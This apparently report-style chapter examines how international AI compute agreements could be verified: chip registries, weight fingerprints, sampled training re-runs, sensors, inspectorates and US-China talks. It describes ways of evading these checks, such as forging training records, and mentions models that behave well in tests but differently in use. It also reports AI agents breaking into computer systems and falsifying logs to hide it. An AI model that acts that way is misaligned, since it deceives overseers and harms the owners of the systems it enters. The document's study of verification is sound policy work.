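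1. Chip factories record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners report resales and losses. Inspectors then have a directory of who holds which chips.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies whatever part of the weights is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a short digital fingerprint that in practice only that copy will match.
3. For each training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights. It gives the inspectors fingerprints of these files but not the files themselves.
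4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. On a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the inspectors re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training. They compare each result with the next checkpoint, and then check whether the run obeyed the rules, such as a cap on total computation.

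The copies have to be taken at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. Re-running only a sample of the transcript keeps the work manageable. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the developer has invented 50 of them, re-running 45 at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one invented stretch and takes under 5 per cent of the original computation.

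The method's weakness is that a re-run might not expose an invented training record. Because of tiny hardware differences, two honest runs never match exactly, so inspectors have to accept a near match, and a forger can exploit the tolerance. Researchers published the re-run method in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model, and others later produced fake records that passed it. A state has advantages those forgers lacked, because it holds the true transcript and may be willing to use twice the original computation to make a convincing fake. Shavit left the problem open.

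As a partial remedy, the chip could store a fingerprint of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer cannot know which weights the chip will later copy. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because much of the data comes from the model's own attempts during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the nuclear inspectorate does, so that a forger does not know every test a fake must pass.

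The same chips also run weather and climate models, which the built-in software cannot reliably tell apart from AI training. Until it can, Shavit would let owners exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips owners chose to have monitored, and inspectors would have to press owners to include a larger share of their chips over time.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so the number they must inspect depends on the share of chips the run used. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a month. If each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips involved will hold evidence. Inspecting 48 chips at random that month gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the developer. If the run used only 500 chips, inspectors would need to examine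 about 480 for the same chance.

The same calculation is encouraging when applied to the whole world. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the best chips of 2023, and a forbidden training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, somewhat fewer than Belfield gives for GPT-4. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the IAEA employed in 2021.

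The estimate assumes that every chip is in the directory and has working logging software, but hundreds of thousands of chips had already left the factory without that software by 2023. The estimate also counts only the people who examine chips, not those who would analyse transcripts, run the trusted computers or argue with governments about access.

### Six partly independent checks

Because any single method can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining several. They divide the task into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared ones. Anyone trying to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations on the first three questions but only 20 per cent of hidden data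 centres, a cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would be only 20 per cent effective.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could address all four questions. One uses security features inside the chips, two attach monitoring devices to the chips from outside, and three rely on people. The paper also describes supporting methods such as satellite images. These methods, and the re-runs that Shavit proposed, are at very different stages of development.

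| Method | Status | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and company records | In use for other purposes | None | Reveal buildings, not what the chips do |
| Tracking chips from factory to owner | Partly in use, to enforce export controls | Makers' and owners' records, spot checks | Chips already sold |
| Reports from staff, and interviews | In use in other fields | Regular private contact with employees | A small and loyal team |
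| National intelligence | In use | None from the other side | Hard for third countries to check |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but hackers have defeated similar ones | Chips' design and software | A flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| Re-running samples of training | Tested in research, and fooled | Transcripts, on a trusted computer | Forged records |
| Power and heat sensors on chips | Proposed | Devices throughout the data centre | Measurement error |
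| Taps on the links between chips | Proposed | Data passing between chips, and redesigned hardware for the best versions | Encrypted traffic |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Proposed | Control over approvals | Whoever controls approvals can abuse them |

Features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security. A treaty would need features that could resist a foreign intelligence service with unlimited physical access. If existing chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

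Devices attached from outside avoid this problem, because they can be simple and each side can take samples apart to look for hidden functions. An accurate count might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise, and precision matters here as it does in plutonium accounting. If sensors can measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5 per cent, the work of 5,000 chips can go undetected.

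Verification methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. A government planning to cheat would choose a small team and watch it closely, and fewer people will need to know about a violation as AI systems take over more of the engineering. A small, closely watched team would also defeat staff reports, interviews and human spies at once, so these three layers are less independent than they look.

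The design comes closest to Ostrom's graduated sanctions in how inspectors should respond to doubtful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for clarification, then open a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, and only later call for a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty. This limits the harm from false alarms, which would probably be common in a system that relies on noisy sensors. For a serious violation, the options include sanctions, export controls and even attacks on data centres, which again depend on some powerful state being willing to act.

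### Secrets on both sides

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better reactor, but AI inspectors would be handling a model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer's data and methods are nearly as valuable, and a military model may reveal how its owner plans to use it. A state would also worry that monitoring devices could contain tools for spying or sabotage.

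Shavit's trusted computer addresses part of this. The developer would bring its files to a machine that both sides guard, and only the verdict would leave the room. If the inspectors ran 1,000 tests and took away only a pass or fail for each, they would leave with at most 125 bytes of information, whereas one checkpoint of a large model may fill terabytes. The inspectors could therefore keep their tests secret, so that the developer could not prepare for them, and the developer would still know that its model could not leak through the results. Data centres that do not want visitors could remove any storage from the selected chips and send them to a neutral site.

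Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a small version of this with OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. They piloted safety tests on hardware designed to keep each party's information from the other. Because both parties wanted the test to work, the pilot shows that the software runs, but not that it would withstand an attempt to break it.

Protection also makes verification more expensive. Shavit notes that developers would accept a system that added 1 per cent to the cost of training far more readily than one that added 20 per cent. On a billion-dollar run, the difference is 190 million dollars. Very strict inspection could therefore reduce the number of states willing to sign, as the history of arms control also suggests. A moderately reliable system may be worth more than an excellent one if the main powers would accept only the first.

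### What happens when checking gets expensive

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how the cost of monitoring affects developers' behaviour. In the game, users decide whether to use an AI product and whether to check that it is safe, while developers choose between safe and unsafe development. Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. A developer earns 4 units each time someone uses its product, safe development costs 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe product is 0.1.

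An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks leaves the unsafe developer after the first round, cutting its average over ten rounds to 0.39. Safe development therefore earns more on average if at least 12 per cent of users check, so a small minority can protect the users who don't.

That minority is hard to keep. Once developers behave well, a user who checks gets the same safe product as everyone else but also bears the cost of checking, so users drift towards blind trust, which is again second-order free riding. In the simulations, when checking cost little, developers quickly became safe and stayed safe. When each check cost 0.5, safety came and went in cycles as users stopped checking, developers cut corners, users started checking again, and developers returned to safe work. When each check cost 1, a quarter of what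 the product was worth to the user, developers stayed unsafe after their first lapse and users gave up on the product.

Users who learned by trial and error did better. Safe development survived a checking cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and collapsed only at 2, because some users, experimenting occasionally, still checked after checking had stopped looking worthwhile. A rule that requires some checks every year, even without suspicion, might have a similar effect, as the compulsory watch did in some Dutch *marken*.

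A larger fine also works in the model. Once it exceeds 0.5, the cost of safety, developers stay safe even if nobody checks. But developers in the model pay the fine every time someone uses an unsafe product, which assumes that the regulator always notices. If the regulator noticed only one case in five, the fine would have to exceed 2.5.

The model covers customers and companies, not states. A customer who distrusts a product can stop using it, but a government cannot avoid living alongside a rival's AI. If it cannot check the rival, it will most likely drop its own precautions. Expensive monitoring would then lead both states to race, which is worse than the outcome in the model, where customers abandon the product.

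### An inspectorate for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would spread the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate it properly. Government institutes would first test models and cooperate with each other, then agree on safeguards at international summits, then monitor compliance, and only then try out audits and inspections. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have already taken the first steps by forming a network of AI safety institutes, although China was not a member when Belfield wrote.

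The main sanction would be loss of access to the most advanced chips. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import them. This avoids a weakness of most treaties by giving countries something they want for joining and taking it away if they break the rules. The sanction would have less force against a country that can make good chips itself, which China has been working hard to do. The countries that control the supply could also use certification to hold back competitors, and others would suspect them of it even if they did not.

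Baker and colleagues leave open who should do the checking. In nuclear arms control, the IAEA inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. As a third option, Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the rivals to check each other. A country that could not check China's conduct could reasonably expect the United States to do so in its own interest, and vice versa. This is mutual monitoring by the two parties who care most, though smaller countries would have to hope that the two never privately agreed to overlook each other's violations.

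Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, but governments could set up channels for staff reports at short notice. Sensors would first have to be designed, tested and mass-produced. Secure chips would have to come with new generations of hardware, and older chips would stay in use until they wore out. Shavit advised adding the hardware features early, since every year of delay puts more unmonitored chips into the world. Industry estimates put shipments of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip, at half a million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

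### Whether checking can keep up

Those who think verification is feasible stress that the industry is concentrated and that several methods used together can provide redundancy. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. They also argue that politics can change suddenly, as when the Cuban missile crisis pushed enemies to cooperate, and that an AI disaster or near miss might have the same effect. They therefore consider it urgent to have tested tools ready when governments want them.

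Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals, though plausible on paper, are some way from working devices. They expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The attempts to forge training records give reason for caution, because each defence so far has failed once someone seriously tried to break it.

Any fixed limit also becomes harder to verify over time. Suppose that each year better algorithms and faster chips halve the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, while the number of chips in the world doubles. The share of chips used in a forbidden run then falls by three-quarters a year, and inspectors need four times as large a sample. Shavit's 232 inspectors would become about 3,700 after two years. If the limit instead rises with the most advanced models, forbidden runs stay large and the number of inspectors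 stays manageable, but last year's dangerous model becomes legal or undetectable. Baker and colleagues accept this, and see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before everyone has them, not as a permanent ban.

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about speed. Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, and if they finish a new system before anyone has understood the last one, inspection will always be out of date. The paper proposes that every laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. This would at least show whether the gap between the two is growing, and a company could start publishing without waiting for a treaty. The paper also reports Amodei's views that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely.

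Accounting for chips can establish which model a developer trained, on what data and with how much computation, but not whether the model is safe. Someone has to define "not dangerous" in measurable terms, and existing tests measure risk badly. A model that behaves well in tests but differently in use could pass every inspection, much as a ship with an approved ballast system can still discharge dirty water. Limits on the size of training runs avoid this difficulty only by using size as a rough measure of danger.

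### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official steps between states are far behind these designs. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names may not matter for talks, but a treaty would have to define what it covered.

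When the United States and China announced their channel for communicating about AI incidents, it had no starting date, and they had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also reports that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These steps do not limit what either country may build, so inspectors would have nothing to verify.

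Even a warning channel would depend on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. California's law requires some of this reporting, but to the state rather than the federal government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

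Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and neither wants to reveal information about its position. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

Triolo named one likely trigger for a warning, an AI agent from one country getting into computer systems in the other. This would be fairly easy to check, because the victim can see the damage without inspecting anyone's data centre, as Hugging Face did in July. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If China or the United States suffered such a break-in without receiving a warning, and could trace the agent to the other country, it would know that something had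 gone wrong with the other's reporting. Tracing would be harder if the agent covered its tracks, as those in the Hugging Face attack tried to do by falsifying logs.
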